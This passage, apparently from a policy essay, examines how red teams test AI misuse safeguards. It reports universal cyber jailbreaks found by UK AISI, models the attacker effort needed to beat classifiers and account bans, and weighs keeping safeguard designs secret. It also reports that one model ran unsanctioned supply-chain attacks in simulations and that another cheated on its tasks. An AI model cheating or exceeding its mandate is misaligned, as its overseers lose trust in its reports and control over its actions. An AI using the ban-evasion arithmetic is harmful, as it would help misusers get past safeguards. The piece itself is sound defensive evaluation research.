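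The institutes also received a lot of other help along with the information. AISI met OpenAI's technical teams about once a week, and a tester who can ask an engineer why an attack failed may do very well without any documents. Anthropic credits sustained collaboration, separately from the documents, with uncovering more complex weaknesses. Skill matters as well. Anthropic's two-stage cascade held against bounty participants but not experts, and nobody has published a test that varies testers' knowledge of the safeguards while holding skill fixed.

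Some of the improvement in OpenAI's safeguards would probably have come without AISI. The company ran three safeguard-testing campaigns totaling more than 5,000 hours and worked with other outside partners. Md Raz, a doctoral student at New York University who studies AI security, told CyberScoop that in his experience commercial models get harder to jailbreak with each release.

A briefing could even do harm. A list of known weaknesses reflects what the developer already suspects, and testers who start from it may spend their time on variations of old attacks. Neither account shows any sign of this. OpenAI's configuration failures suggest the opposite, since the company probably didn't know about them and so couldn't have documented them for testers.

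It is likely, then, that design information speeds up expert testers. The accounts from 2025 give no idea by how much.

### Tests of later models

OpenAI has since published its safeguard results mainly in system cards, the documents that accompany a model's release and describe its tests and protections. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) and OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra give varying amounts of detail about what testers could see:

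| Model and testers | What they saw of the safeguards | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, UK AISI | Not stated | A universal cyber jailbreak, after six hours of expert work |
| GPT-5.6, UK AISI | The monitor's reasoning, exact policy wording, live classifier labels | Universal cyber jailbreaks in every round, often within hours |
| GPT-5.6, four private red teams | The monitor's reasoning, live classifier labels | An unstated number of weaknesses, all mitigated before launch according to OpenAI |
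| Astra, OpenAI's own red team | Internal safeguard policies, and the model's own reasoning | New jailbreaks that drew out help with developing exploits |
| Astra, four private red teams | Blocking decisions at different stages of the stack | No jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria |

AISI found a jailbreak that got GPT-5.5 to give forbidden answers to every malicious cyber query OpenAI supplied, including in long sessions where the model worked as an agent. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but AISI couldn't check whether the final ones worked because the version it received had a configuration problem. OpenAI reports that the launch version blocked all the verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks from its external red-teaming campaigns, but it describes those campaigns separately from AISI's test. CAISI also examined GPT-5.5, but the only CAISI tests OpenAI describes are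 of the model's cyber and biological capabilities.

The GPT-5.6 result is worse for OpenAI, and the access AISI had is much clearer. The cyber safeguards on Sol, the flagship version, blocked roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on earlier models. AISI still found universal jailbreaks in every round, including some that let the model carry out long tasks such as discovering vulnerabilities and developing exploits, so blocking more activity evidently doesn't make a system much harder for an expert to break.

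The jailbreaks also appeared to leave the model's skill intact on public tests of offensive security. This is less reassuring than Cunningham and colleagues' work, in which attacks on Claude made it much worse at science questions. OpenAI's automated search, which used the equivalent of over 700,000 hours on a standard AI chip, also found little loss of skill. When nothing blocked it, the model solved 83.0% of tasks on CyberGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, with the search's best universal jailbreak and 83.6% without a jailbreak. With the real safeguards in place, the jailbroken model solved 10.0% at first, and 0% after OpenAI added further protections.

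OpenAI gives no such closing figure for AISI's jailbreaks. It reports only that it had "worked to reproduce and mitigate" the ones AISI reported, and that AISI expects further red teaming to find similar ones. This suggests that OpenAI had dealt with the individual attacks but that AISI thought the underlying weakness remained.

The contrast with the summer of 2025, when universal attacks became laborious, may be mostly due to the difference between biology and cyber. On OpenAI's own set of difficult cases, the GPT-5.6 monitoring system caught 94.8% of high-risk biological activity and 80.6% of high-risk cyber activity. Defenders and attackers ask for much of the same cyber work, which makes their requests harder for a classifier to tell apart. OpenAI gives no AISI result for GPT-5.6's biological safeguards. It also doesn't say how many flags the cyber jailbreaks set off, so readers can't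 tell whether OpenAI would have banned the attacker before they finished.

Differences between the models and in what counted as a finding may partly explain why testers who know more seem to find more in the table. For GPT-5.6, private testers could read the monitor's reasoning, and they found weaknesses. For Astra, OpenAI lists only feedback on blocking decisions, and private testers found nothing that qualified. But Astra is also a harder target, since it refuses far more of OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests than GPT-5.6 Sol does. The criteria may have changed too. To count against Astra, a jailbreak had to unlock behaviour that OpenAI's policies forbid while preserving the model's ability to do the work. OpenAI doesn't say whether its own red team's findings would have met those criteria.

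### What the institutes have not reported

Astra is OpenAI's first model at the company's Critical level for cyber capability, and OpenAI's chapter on its safeguards mentions no test by either institute. AISI studied the model's monitorability, meaning how well an observer could detect misbehaviour from its reasoning and actions. On 28 September 2026, AISI reported that in simulations Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which reach a target through software it depends on, more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Both studies concern what the model might do on its own, so they don't show whether a user can jailbreak it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) bases its claim of greater jailbreak resistance on internal and external testing without naming an institute.

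The card includes an outside check on biology by SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. Astra with its safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and answered 95.3% of the harmless ones, down from 99%. The check measures which requests Astra refuses when people ask plainly, so it doesn't measure how well the safeguards hold up against testers like AISI's, who change their attack after each failure.

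OpenAI protects two newer, smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, with the same set of safeguards it described for GPT-5.6. If AISI was right to expect more jailbreaks of GPT-5.6, Sol and Luna will probably have more too, though their improved refusal training may prevent some.

The public record is less complete for Anthropic's recent models. CAISI tested Claude Fable 5. The titles of AISI's posts up to 26 October 2026 don't mention a safeguard test of Claude Opus 5.5, but they also omit the GPT-5.6 safeguard test, which certainly took place. In May 2026 AISI also agreed to collaborate with Microsoft on safeguard testing, among other things, but no later post title mentions a result.

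AISI sometimes publishes safeguard results itself. In October 2026 it reported on pretraining data filtering, which means removing dangerous material before a model learns from it. It tested the method on open-weight protein models, which anyone can download and modify. AISI found that the filtering was effective and selective but might not survive further training. Disclosure is a smaller problem for open-weight models, because an attacker with the weights can study the protected model as closely as AISI can.

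For commercial products, the public usually learns the results from the developer's own account. OpenAI describes the safeguard chapters of its recent cards as public summaries of an internal report, and leaves out details that could help attackers. This is reasonable, but outsiders can't check how much of a tester's findings the summary includes. METR (2026), a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, disclosed that it had evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard NDA and that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve its post. METR was testing capabilities, though, and OpenAI doesn't say in its passages on AISI whether similar terms apply to the institute.

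Unfavorable findings have been published despite the controls on publication. METR reported that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on its tasks at an unusually high rate, and OpenAI itself published AISI's six-hour jailbreak and the repeated failures that followed. This makes the lack of published results on Astra's safeguards harder to interpret. The most likely explanation is that AISI ran out of time before the launch, since it had only limited time for its monitorability study and couldn't complete the part that tested Astra as an agent. It is also possible that AISI tested the safeguards and nobody has published the result.

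## What a bypass found with inside knowledge says about real attackers

UK AISI's testers needed six hours of expert work to find a universal cyber jailbreak in GPT-5.5. That figure is hard to interpret because OpenAI didn't say what the testers knew about the safeguards. If they had the monitor's reasoning and the exact policy wording, as they did for GPT-5.6, an outsider might need weeks to find the same attack, or might never find it. If they had only public information, an equally skilled outsider could probably find it in a day.

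A failed test by people without inside information is also ambiguous, because the safeguards may be strong or the testers may have run out of time before reaching a weakness that a briefed tester would have checked early. Successes by informed testers therefore tend to overstate the danger from outsiders, while failures by uninformed testers tend to understate it.

OpenAI noted of its own 2025 tests that real attackers would not have AISI's inside information, tools or exemption from bans. The point is fair, but it holds only while the information stays private, and a company could use the same argument to dismiss any weakness that a well-briefed tester finds. To support the argument, a company would need to estimate how much harder the attack would be for an outsider.

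### What a failed attack proves

Suppose attacks on a safeguard are independent and each has the same probability p of working. The chance that n attacks all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives a p of about 3/n, the highest success rate that is still reasonably compatible with n failures. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Kaur (2026) applies it to AI testing in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. A model that gives no harmful answers to 520 test prompts could still have a harm rate of up to 0.57%.

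Red teamers' attempts aren't independent, though. If a tester sends a hundred messages, adjusting each one to the previous reply, Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial. A single failed trial proves very little, because it is compatible with a safeguard that 95 out of 100 such campaigns would break.

The success rate estimated from a bounty depends on whether hours or participants count as trials. In Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers bounty, about 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours and found no universal jailbreak. If every hour were an independent trial, the rule of three would put the success rate below one per 1,000 hours, but if every participant were a trial, up to 1.6% of similar people could succeed.

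Even participants aren't fully independent, since they read the same papers and try many of the same tricks. The usual correction divides the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of a group of similar trials and ρ is the correlation within it. Kaur applies it to test prompts written from the same template, where groups of 25 with a correlation of 0.1 lose about 70% of their apparent information. Treating all 183 participants as one group with the same correlation leaves the equivalent of about ten independent people, and ten failures are compatible with a success rate of 26%. That figure is only an illustration, because Kaur calls the correction a rough approximation and nobody has published a measured correlation for jailbreakers. But Anthropic's two-stage cascade survived its bounty and then fell to expert attack, which also suggests that surviving a bounty is weaker evidence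 than the number of participants implies.

Missing information is one likely source of this correlation. If all the testers lack the same fact about the design, more searching may keep failing for the same reason. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) tests attacks on language models that grade other models' output, which is close to what a safeguard monitor does. It leaves attackers who know the system prompt, filtering rules or detection method to future work, and describes this setting as especially relevant to deployed products whose defences stay fixed. Good results for a defence in this kind of study are therefore weak evidence of how it would hold up if its design leaked.

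### Why effort is a better measure than success

Knowing only that an expert team bypassed a safeguard can be almost as uninformative as knowing only that the team failed. According to UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested. If AISI breaks strong and weak safeguards alike, another success doesn't show how strong the safeguard was.

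Kaur measures how informative a campaign is by comparing how often it succeeds against an unsafe system and against an acceptable one. If the rates are 90% and 10%, a single failed campaign shifts the odds ninefold towards the system being acceptable. If they are 90% and 85%, it shifts the odds by a factor of only 1.5. The success rate against the unsafe system is the same in both cases, so a published rate is hard to use without the corresponding rate against an acceptable system.

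The time an attack takes distinguishes systems much better than its success rate does. AISI tested two leading systems, released six months apart, for biological misuse. A tester broke the earlier one in 10 minutes by finding and applying a publicly known vulnerability. Breaking the later one required a new attack and took over 7 hours, roughly 40 times the effort, although the two attacks worked about equally well once found. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) similarly argues that success rates for attacks on AI agents ignore the effort involved. It proposes giving the attacker a fixed number of strategies, with a limit on the number of turns for each, and measuring how soon the first jailbreak comes.

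AISI measured how long expert testers took, and it expects that a novice would need far longer than 7 hours to develop a similar attack. It also warns that a model's compliance doesn't show whether its answer is accurate or whether a novice could use it. AISI compares the two systems without stating what the testers knew about either one, so that knowledge could explain some of the fortyfold difference in time.

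### The five-step principles

In February 2025, the AI Security Institute proposed a general procedure for judging misuse safeguards:

1. The developer states what the safeguards must achieve, which attackers it has in mind and what it assumes. "Users may not use the model for malicious cyberattacks" becomes "safeguards must prevent users from doing so".
2. It lists the safeguards it plans to use.
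3. It gathers evidence, such as red-teaming of the whole stack and of single components, tests on fixed sets of prompts, and automated attacks. Outsiders should collect some of this evidence or assess it.
4. It plans regular reassessment, because new jailbreaks can weaken safeguards that were good enough at launch.
5. It decides whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient, writes down why, and shows the justification to relevant outsiders for criticism. It may also publish a redacted version.

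How much a bypass that needs inside knowledge matters depends largely on the attackers named in step 1. It matters a great deal if the requirement covers foreign intelligence services, which might steal the design, or former employees, who might remember it. It matters less if the requirement covers only a lone novice. The principles don't specify how much evidence is enough, but UK AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* (May 2025) addresses which measurements developers should use and what thresholds they should set for them.

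### The example safety case and its uplift model

AISI's answer, written with outside collaborators, is the example safety case by Clymer and colleagues. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In this one, a hypothetical developer argues that the risk its assistant adds stays within a fixed threshold because the assistant could cause serious harm only by helping novices along one known route, the safeguards and response procedures keep the risk on that route below the threshold, and the safeguards will stay in place.

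The developer tests some components separately, such as rapid patching and the time penalties that stand in for account bans, and combines the results. A real attacker can use only a few answers a day, but a tester with a fresh jailbreak could rush through every forbidden question before the next daily update. So during the test the developer also patches after a small number of successful answers.

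These tests give the time an attacker needs to get a certain number of answers past the safeguards. The uplift model then converts the time into risk. For any situation A, such as no assistant, an assistant without safeguards, or the assistant as released, the yearly risk is

$$R(A) = a\,D \int_0^\infty p_A(t)\, f_T(t)\, dt$$

Here, a is the number of attempts per year, D is the expected damage from a success, p_A(t) is the probability that a novice who spends time t succeeds, and f_T(t) describes how long novices are willing to keep trying. The uplift is the risk with the released assistant minus the risk with no assistant.

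The safeguards affect the released assistant's risk by delaying the novice:

$$p_{\text{post}}\big(r/Q + E(r)\big) = p_{\text{pre}}(r/Q)$$

Q is the number of requests a novice can use per day, and E(r) is the time needed to get r answers past the safeguards. A novice with, say, a 5% chance of success after 20 days with an unprotected assistant still reaches 5%, but E(r) later. The safeguards reduce risk because some people give up before then. Threat experts estimate the number of attempts, the damage and people's persistence. Tests of the model's capabilities inform the unprotected success curve and Q, and red-teaming supplies E(r).

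Because E(r) comes from the testers, it depends on what they know. Testers who know more than real attackers make E(r) too small and the estimated risk too high, which errs on the side of caution, while testers who know less make the product look safer than it is. Clymer and colleagues' rule that testers need at least a novice's means therefore applies to information too, including any description of the safeguards that the developer plans to publish at launch.

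The model rests on some strong assumptions, including that the assistant changes the risk only through time and that novices ask the same questions, in the same order, as they would without safeguards. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of the assumptions are false but think a developer can choose conservative versions of all of them. They call it a toy model with highly uncertain parameters and warn that too much caution would amount to "crying wolf". The approach works badly when a few answers are enough to cause serious harm or when the harm could follow within days.

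After release, testers keep attacking for months and look for jailbreaks online and on black markets. If the estimated risk is on course to exceed the threshold, the developer has one month to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access. That deadline is an arbitrary placeholder. The paper tests it by simulating a universal jailbreak that suddenly makes the safeguards useless. With the example parameters, the risk takes three months to cross the threshold, because novices' projects are slow. A leaked design would probably weaken the safeguards less, since attackers would still have to find the jailbreak.

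### An invented example

The numbers here are invented to show how the calculation works. A briefed tester who is exempt from bans finds a universal jailbreak after 40 hours and 800 flags. In the real product, the developer bans an account after 4 flags, and opening a new one takes 30 minutes and costs $20.

An attacker with the same skill and the same design details would use up 800 / 4 = 200 accounts. Replacing them takes 100 hours, so the attack takes 140 hours and costs $4,000. If an attacker who doesn't know the design has to search three times as long and triggers three times as many flags, they need 600 accounts, 420 hours and $12,000.

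In general, for a search of h hours that triggers F flags, with a ban after b flags, m hours and c dollars per new account, and a multiplier s for not knowing the design,

$$\text{hours} = s\left(h + \frac{F}{b}\,m\right), \qquad \text{dollars} = s\,\frac{F}{b}\,c$$

The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change to the example | Hours, knowing the design | Hours, not knowing it | Dollars, knowing the design | Dollars, not knowing it |
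|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 140 | 420 | 4,000 | 12,000 |
| Ban after the first flag | 440 | 1,320 | 16,000 | 48,000 |
| Ban after 20 flags | 60 | 180 | 800 | 2,400 |
| New account takes 5 minutes | 57 | 170 | 4,000 | 12,000 |
| Attacker searches at half speed but triggers a quarter of the flags | 105 | 315 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Not knowing the design multiplies the search by 1.5 | 140 | 210 | 4,000 | 6,000 |
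| Not knowing the design multiplies the search by 10 | 140 | 1,400 | 4,000 | 40,000 |

The ban rule matters about as much as secrecy. With a ban after the first flag, an attacker who knows the whole design needs 440 hours, slightly more than an attacker who knows nothing about it needs under the four-flag rule. But a one-flag rule would also ban many legitimate users.

Cost is a weak barrier in most rows. Under the original ban rule, not knowing the design would have to make the search 7.5 times as long before the accounts cost $30,000, the upper limit Clymer and colleagues set for a novice's budget.

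The 800 flags are probably an overestimate for a real attacker, because the tester lost no accounts or time to bans. The example also assumes that the developer treats each new account as unrelated to the others. If the developer can link accounts through payment details or behaviour, 200 accounts from one person would be very conspicuous, and the attack might fail altogether.

The factor of three is the only number in the original example that depends on the design staying secret, and no developer has published a measurement of it. A leak reduces it to one for any attacker who gets the documents. That attacker then needs 140 hours and $4,000 instead of 420 hours and $12,000, although the product has not changed. How much this should worry a developer also depends on how likely a leak is.

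To convert these evasion times into risk with the uplift model, suppose that novices' persistence follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 200 hours, and that attackers do all the evasion work at the start, as with a universal jailbreak that nobody patches. Ignoring what people could do without AI, the remaining risk is the unprotected risk multiplied by e^(−E/200), where E is the evasion time in hours. About 50% of the risk remains when attackers know the design and need 140 hours, compared with about 12% when the design is secret and they need 420. A leak to every attacker would therefore quadruple the risk. Secrecy makes less difference against more persistent attackers. If novices persisted for 1,000 hours on average, the figures would be 87% and 66%, so a leak would increase the risk by only about a third, but the safeguards would do little in either case.

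The estimates above are for one attacker working alone. A hundred equally skilled people could instead search independently, with the first to succeed posting the method. If each hour of search is equally likely to succeed, each person would need to search on average for only about a hundredth of the solo time, or roughly 4 hours without the design and 1.4 hours with it. The solo figures are most relevant to attackers who keep their finds to themselves and have to do their own searching.

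### Running informed and uninformed tests side by side

A developer could measure the factor of three instead of guessing it, by comparing briefed and unbriefed teams of similar skill. The teams would need the same safeguards, forbidden questions and rules on bans. Graders would score the answers without knowing which team submitted them, and the developer would record each team's flags as well as its hours. It would have to delay fixes until every team had finished, because patching one team's discovery would change the safeguards the others were testing. Delaying fixes is safe on a test copy but not on a live product.

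The uninformed teams still need everything the developer has published. In a related request, the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2024), a US non-profit, commented on draft federal guidance about misuse that developers should teach their red teams the common ways of bypassing safeguards and have them test in realistic deployment conditions.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors need at least black-box access, because the results are guaranteed to reflect how the system behaves in practice. For misuse safeguards, that guarantee is weaker when testers are exempt from bans, because the public can't buy that version of the product. The uninformed teams should therefore face real bans or take a realistic time penalty in place of each ban.

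If the informed and uninformed teams took about the same time, secrecy would add little, and the developer could brief more testers at little risk. If only the informed teams succeeded, the developer would know that secrecy was hiding a real weakness, which it should fix. If the uninformed teams were faster, the briefing probably misdirected the informed ones. If every team failed, the developer would have better evidence of strength than from either kind of team alone, provided the teams were capable of succeeding. Kaur suggests checking this with a positive control, a reference model known to have the capability in question. For safeguards, the equivalent could be an older classifier with a known hole. If a team can't break the old version in the allotted time, its failure against the new one is weak evidence that the new one is strong.

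The design needs more than one team of each kind. If search times follow an exponential distribution and the briefing makes no difference, an uninformed team will take at least three times as long as an informed one in a quarter of pairings. With five teams of each kind, the uninformed teams' average time will be at least three times the informed teams' average only about one time in twenty.

In the invented example, five informed teams at 40 hours each and five uninformed teams at 120 hours each would need 800 hours in total, far fewer than the more than 5,000 hours OpenAI reported for its biological safeguard testing in 2025. The shortage of skilled testers before a launch is a more serious problem, since ten teams at AISI's level may not exist, and hours spent without a briefing will probably produce fewer fixes. Bounty participants are a cheaper uninformed group, but comparing them with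 expert teams would mix the effect of information with the effect of skill.

A staged test would need fewer people. Every team starts without inside knowledge, and after a fixed time the developer briefs a random half of the teams that haven't yet succeeded. Because all the teams have had the same preparation, any later difference between the halves is probably due to the briefing. The test resembles a leak, in which people already attacking the product suddenly get the documents, but it doesn't show how fast a newcomer with the full design would be.

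The other main objection is that an informed team's knowledge spreads. An expert who has been briefed can't serve on an uninformed team until a redesign makes the information out of date. The community of skilled jailbreakers is small, and a hint from a friend on an informed team could leak confidential information and spoil the comparison. Kaur's condition that repeated trials share nothing would be difficult to enforce. Developers could limit the exposure by giving some teams only the architecture and others only the content policy. This would also show which item shortens the search most, but it would need even more teams.

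For the release decision, the informed teams' effort is the safer number to use in an uplift model, because it remains roughly valid if the design leaks. If a developer's risk is acceptable only with the uninformed teams' number, its safety case depends on the design staying secret. The developer should list that assumption in the safety case and say what it would do if the design leaked.

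## Whether a safeguard should hold when its design is known

A developer whose safety case depends on a secret design is breaking Kerckhoffs's principle, one of the oldest rules in security. It requires a cipher to stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Security engineers apply the principle far beyond ciphers, and they dismiss systems that depend on nobody finding out how they work as "security by obscurity". However, some of the reasons behind the principle apply much better than others to classifiers.

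### What Kerckhoffs asked for

The principle comes from Auguste Kerckhoffs's *La cryptographie militaire* (1883). Kerckhoffs, a linguist who taught German in Paris, thought that a few people exchanging letters for a short time could use almost any ingenious code. An army needed something better, because many officers would use the same method for years and couldn't change it at will. He set six requirements. Three were practical: the cipher had to work by telegraph, be portable and be easy to use. Experts disagreed about the other three:

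- The cipher should be unbreakable in practice, if not mathematically.
- It should not require secrecy, and it should cause no trouble if it falls into enemy hands.
- The key should be easy to remember without written notes, and easy to change.

By "secrecy" Kerckhoffs meant hiding the tables, codebooks and devices, since the key would stay secret in any case. He argued that if too many people held a secret system, the enemy could capture it in any battle one of them fought in, even if nobody betrayed it. He rejected the French army's codebook for this reason, and also an Austrian colonel's cipher device that allowed endless variations. He wanted a method that military schools could teach openly and neighbouring countries could copy. Officers who had learned to break codes would also make fewer of the mistakes that reveal keys.

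Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) recount in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* that Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, later shortened the principle to "The enemy knows the system being used". They concede that hiding a design makes a system harder to attack, because the attacker first has to work out the design. They object to relying on obscurity as the main protection, because it creates false confidence, but they don't think every detail of a system has to be public. The principle is therefore a test of the design, and a developer could pass it without publishing anything.

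### Testing the premises on classifiers

Kerckhoffs could tolerate an enemy learning a cipher's design because the key was still secret. Swire (2001) points out in *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* that a thief who steals one person's key still has to start from scratch on everyone else's messages. A classifier has no equivalent of separate keys, so a universal jailbreak that works from one account will usually work from all of them.

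The classifier's weights are secret and numerous, but they differ from a good cryptographic key, which is random and unrelated to the design. They come from training towards a goal that the developer has often made public, so two classifiers trained to block the same chemical-weapons help may well share blind spots even if their weights differ. The blocking threshold is easier to change, but its narrow range would make it a very short key.

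Kerckhoffs also assumed that a strong cipher was available. He accepted that no open system could be mathematically unbreakable but was confident that some could be unbreakable in practice. No misuse safeguard has reached that standard, as UK AISI has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested. Swire describes periods in the history of codes when the best codebreakers could read anything the best code makers sent. Publishing a known flaw at such a time would have told more people how to exploit it without suggesting any improvement, so hiding it was reasonable. Safeguards today are somewhere between that situation and modern encryption, because experts still break them but need more and more time to do so, at least for biology.

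A classifier that misses 5% of attacks can still be very useful. Kerckhoffs faced a similar argument from some officers, who thought a cipher only had to resist for three or four hours because military orders were useless to the enemy after that. He replied that some messages stay sensitive for longer, such as a besieged commander's report to the army coming to relieve him. He added that once the enemy has broken one message, it can immediately read every later message in the same key. This second point applies fully to universal jailbreaks, which an attacker can find once and reuse until the developer blocks them.

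Replacing a compromised cipher key restores full security because the new key has nothing in common with the old one. A retrained classifier, by contrast, shares most of its data, its policy and probably many of its weaknesses with its predecessor. Kerckhoffs thought that armies should be able to change keys at will but would be wrong to count on doing so in a long campaign. AI developers can change their safeguards more easily than his generals could change keys, because they can update a product on their own servers without reaching anyone in the field.

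Kerckhoffs's worry about secrets shared among many people applies to some safeguards more than others. An army had to give its codebook to officers whom the enemy might capture, but a company can run a classifier without giving any part of it to users. A ban threshold that a dozen employees know is closer to a private code between a few correspondents, which he tolerated, while a content policy that several hundred bounty participants have read is closer to the army's codebook. His principle applies in full to open-weight models, because their users hold the whole system.

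### Anderson's equivalence argument

Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge, argued in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002) that under ideal conditions secrecy makes no difference in the long run, because making attacks easier or harder to find affects attackers and defenders equally. His later paper, *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent*, sets out more fully when this holds and when it fails.

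His model comes from research on software reliability. Testers find the obvious bugs first, and later bugs take longer and longer. After t hours of testing and fixing, the chance that the next test hits a remaining bug is about K/t, where K depends on how good the code was at the start. Now suppose that keeping the design closed makes bugs λ times as hard to find. If only the attackers lack the design, their chance falls to K/(λt). If the testers lacked it too, their t hours were worth only t/λ hours, and the two effects cancel:

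$$\frac{K}{\lambda \cdot (t/\lambda)} = \frac{K}{t}$$

The same arithmetic also covers a leak after uninformed testing, a case that Anderson does not discuss:

| Chance that an attack succeeds | Attackers don't know the design | Attackers know the design |
|---|---|---|
| Testers knew the design | K/(λt) | K/t |
| Testers didn't know the design | K/t | λK/t |

Anderson cites an estimate that λ is between 3 and 5 for mature software. If λ were 3 for a misuse safeguard, a developer that disclosed the design only to its testers would have a third of the risk of a developer that made it public. A developer that briefed nobody and then suffered a leak would have three times the risk of one that made the design public. Open and closed systems are equivalent only when testers and attackers are equally well informed, and a developer can choose to inform them differently.

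Briefed testers matter less if uninformed testers greatly outnumber them. Anderson gives the example of commercial software with dozens of in-house testers and tens of thousands of outside ones. Even if λ were 100, the outsiders' work would soon outweigh the insiders'. Misuse safeguards are less likely to benefit from such a crowd, because many people who attack them don't intend to report what they find.

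The theorem assumes that there are enough bugs for statistics to work, that the bugs are independent, that people find them at random, and that the developer fixes each one immediately. The first assumption surely holds for classifiers, because a request can be worded in so many ways, but the other three fit them badly.

Weaknesses in classifiers are often related, as Anthropic found when its output classifier missed every kind of answer that was harmful only when read with its question. Anderson gives the example of the security processors that banks used to protect cash machine PINs. For about 20 years, few people outside the payment industry took notice of them. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others soon found many more, and the technology became largely ineffective. The lack of known attacks while few people were looking had been very weak evidence that the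 processors were secure. Related weaknesses can also help the defender, since one well-chosen training example may block a whole family of attacks.

Attackers don't search at random. Anderson thinks testing works much better when the testers are hostile, and that evaluators paid by the vendor are often nowhere near as good. In the early 1990s, Sky TV encrypted the channel that showed *Star Trek*, and students in Germany, who could no longer watch it legally, worked hard to break the encryption. This is an argument for offering bounties as well as briefing red teams, since a contractor with full documentation may still be less motivated than someone who badly wants to get in.

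Repairs can also be slow. IBM fixed bugs in its mainframe software the eighth time customers reported them, according to research Anderson cites. His model assumes that a fixed bug never comes back, but retraining a classifier could easily reopen an old hole. The formula K/t describes a system after long testing, so it is of little use for the weeks after a launch, when an informed attacker can immediately check a newly published technique against the design.

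The most serious exception concerns rare bugs. Anderson imagines a system with a million bugs, each of which takes a billion hours on average to find. An attacker needs only about a thousand hours to find one. A defender who spends a million hours will find and fix about a thousand, with roughly a one in a thousand chance that the attacker's bug is among them. If jailbreaks were like this, fixing them one at a time would achieve almost nothing, and slowing the attacker's search would be one of the few useful things a developer could do. Training a classifier on one jailbreak reduces this problem to the extent that it also blocks similar ones.

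### Swire's model of when disclosure helps

Swire's example of a hidden defence is a pit covered with leaves. It works well against the first trespasser, but anyone who survives it can tell others where to step. In his 2001 draft, the value of hiding a defence depends on whether attackers can try repeatedly, learn from each attempt, and pass on what they learn. All three conditions count against hiding a classifier that blocks requests. Attempts take little effort, attackers can see whether each one was blocked, and jailbreakers share their methods online.

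A burglar can walk past a hidden camera many times without learning that it exists. Swire concludes that open designs may suit firewalls and packaged software, but that operators of surveillance and intrusion detection should still keep their methods confidential. A misuse safeguard stack contains both types of defence. A blocking classifier reveals itself when it blocks a request, but users may not notice a monitor that silently flags conversations for later review until a ban reveals it.

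Acting on surveillance can therefore destroy its value. Before the United States entered the First World War, British intelligence deciphered a German telegram offering Mexico an alliance against the Americans. The British wanted the telegram to become public without revealing that they could read German codes, so they made the leak appear to come from inside the Mexican government. An AI developer that bans an account as soon as a rule triggers similarly shows the user what the rule detects. Delaying the ban hides the rule but lets the misuse continue, which is dangerous if the user is asking for help with weapons.

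The published version of the model, by Swire (2004), in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, asks how much a disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders. The answers give four cases, and the examples from AI safeguards here are additions to his model:

| | Helps attackers little | Helps attackers a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps defenders a lot** | Open Source: a well-known class of jailbreak with a proven fix | Information Sharing: a new weakness that other developers' classifiers probably share |
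| **Helps defenders little** | Public Domain: the fact that a product blocks weapons questions | Military: the number of flags that leads to a ban |

Swire thinks disclosure helps defenders more when a product has many users who must protect themselves and no one can reach only the friendly ones. Microsoft couldn't have fixed a flaw in Outlook by telling a few trusted people, because millions of computers needed the patch. In a military setting, commanders know who the defenders are and can order improvements, so disclosure mostly helps the enemy. A hosted AI product resembles the military setting because the company can identify its testers and install every fix itself. But as with ordinary software, anyone can attack it with little effort.

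Dave Aitel, a security specialist, objected that an attacker can run any program as often as necessary. *Security & Obscurity* (Aitel, 2004), his post to a security mailing list, quotes Swire's reply that this isn't always true, for example when the software is on someone else's system and the attacker lacks continuous access. AI companies run their classifiers on their own servers and can ban accounts, so they can make repeated attacks harder than Aitel assumed. His objection still applies to any company that makes new accounts easy to open.

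### The case for secrecy

The best argument for secrecy starts from the fact that no classifier is strong enough to withstand every attack by its design alone. If experts can eventually break every classifier, the developer can realistically aim only to make breaking one slow, expensive and easy to detect. Secrecy helps with all three without adding false positives for legitimate users.

A developer that patches quickly can use a delay to fix a flaw, or replace details that go out of date anyway, while an uninformed attacker is still searching. Some evidence from ordinary software suggests that limiting disclosure slows attacks. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compares attacks on fully disclosed vulnerabilities with attacks on those that researchers disclosed in a limited way. Full disclosure made attacks spread faster, reach more targets and start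 sooner after the report. The study concerns specific flaws rather than designs, and a description of a classifier's architecture is much less useful to an attacker than a working exploit.

Knowledge also spreads more slowly than people assume. Security experts told Swire that many attackers follow a script and can't work out what went wrong if one step fails. Most misuse safeguards are meant to stop novices, and a secret that would delay an expert for only a day may stop a novice altogether. However, novices can use an expert's finished jailbreak without understanding the design.

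An attacker who doesn't know the safeguard's design also has to search longer and so triggers more flags, as in the invented example of the 800 flags. Secrecy and bans therefore reinforce each other. This is close to Swire's idea of making every attack feel like a first one.

Finally, people can evade some rules once they know them. If a product bans accounts after four flags in a week, someone who knows this can stop at three every week. A better classifier won't help, because the rule is working as designed.

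### Secret formulas for tax audits

Tax authorities have used secret enforcement rules for decades. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) selects many returns for audit using formulas known as the Discriminant Function, or DIF. An older IRS paper explains that the agency developed them from the results of a programme that measured taxpayers' compliance. The formulas give each return a score, and the IRS can audit the returns that score highest. The agency found that the scores were highly correlated with how much an audit changes the tax due.

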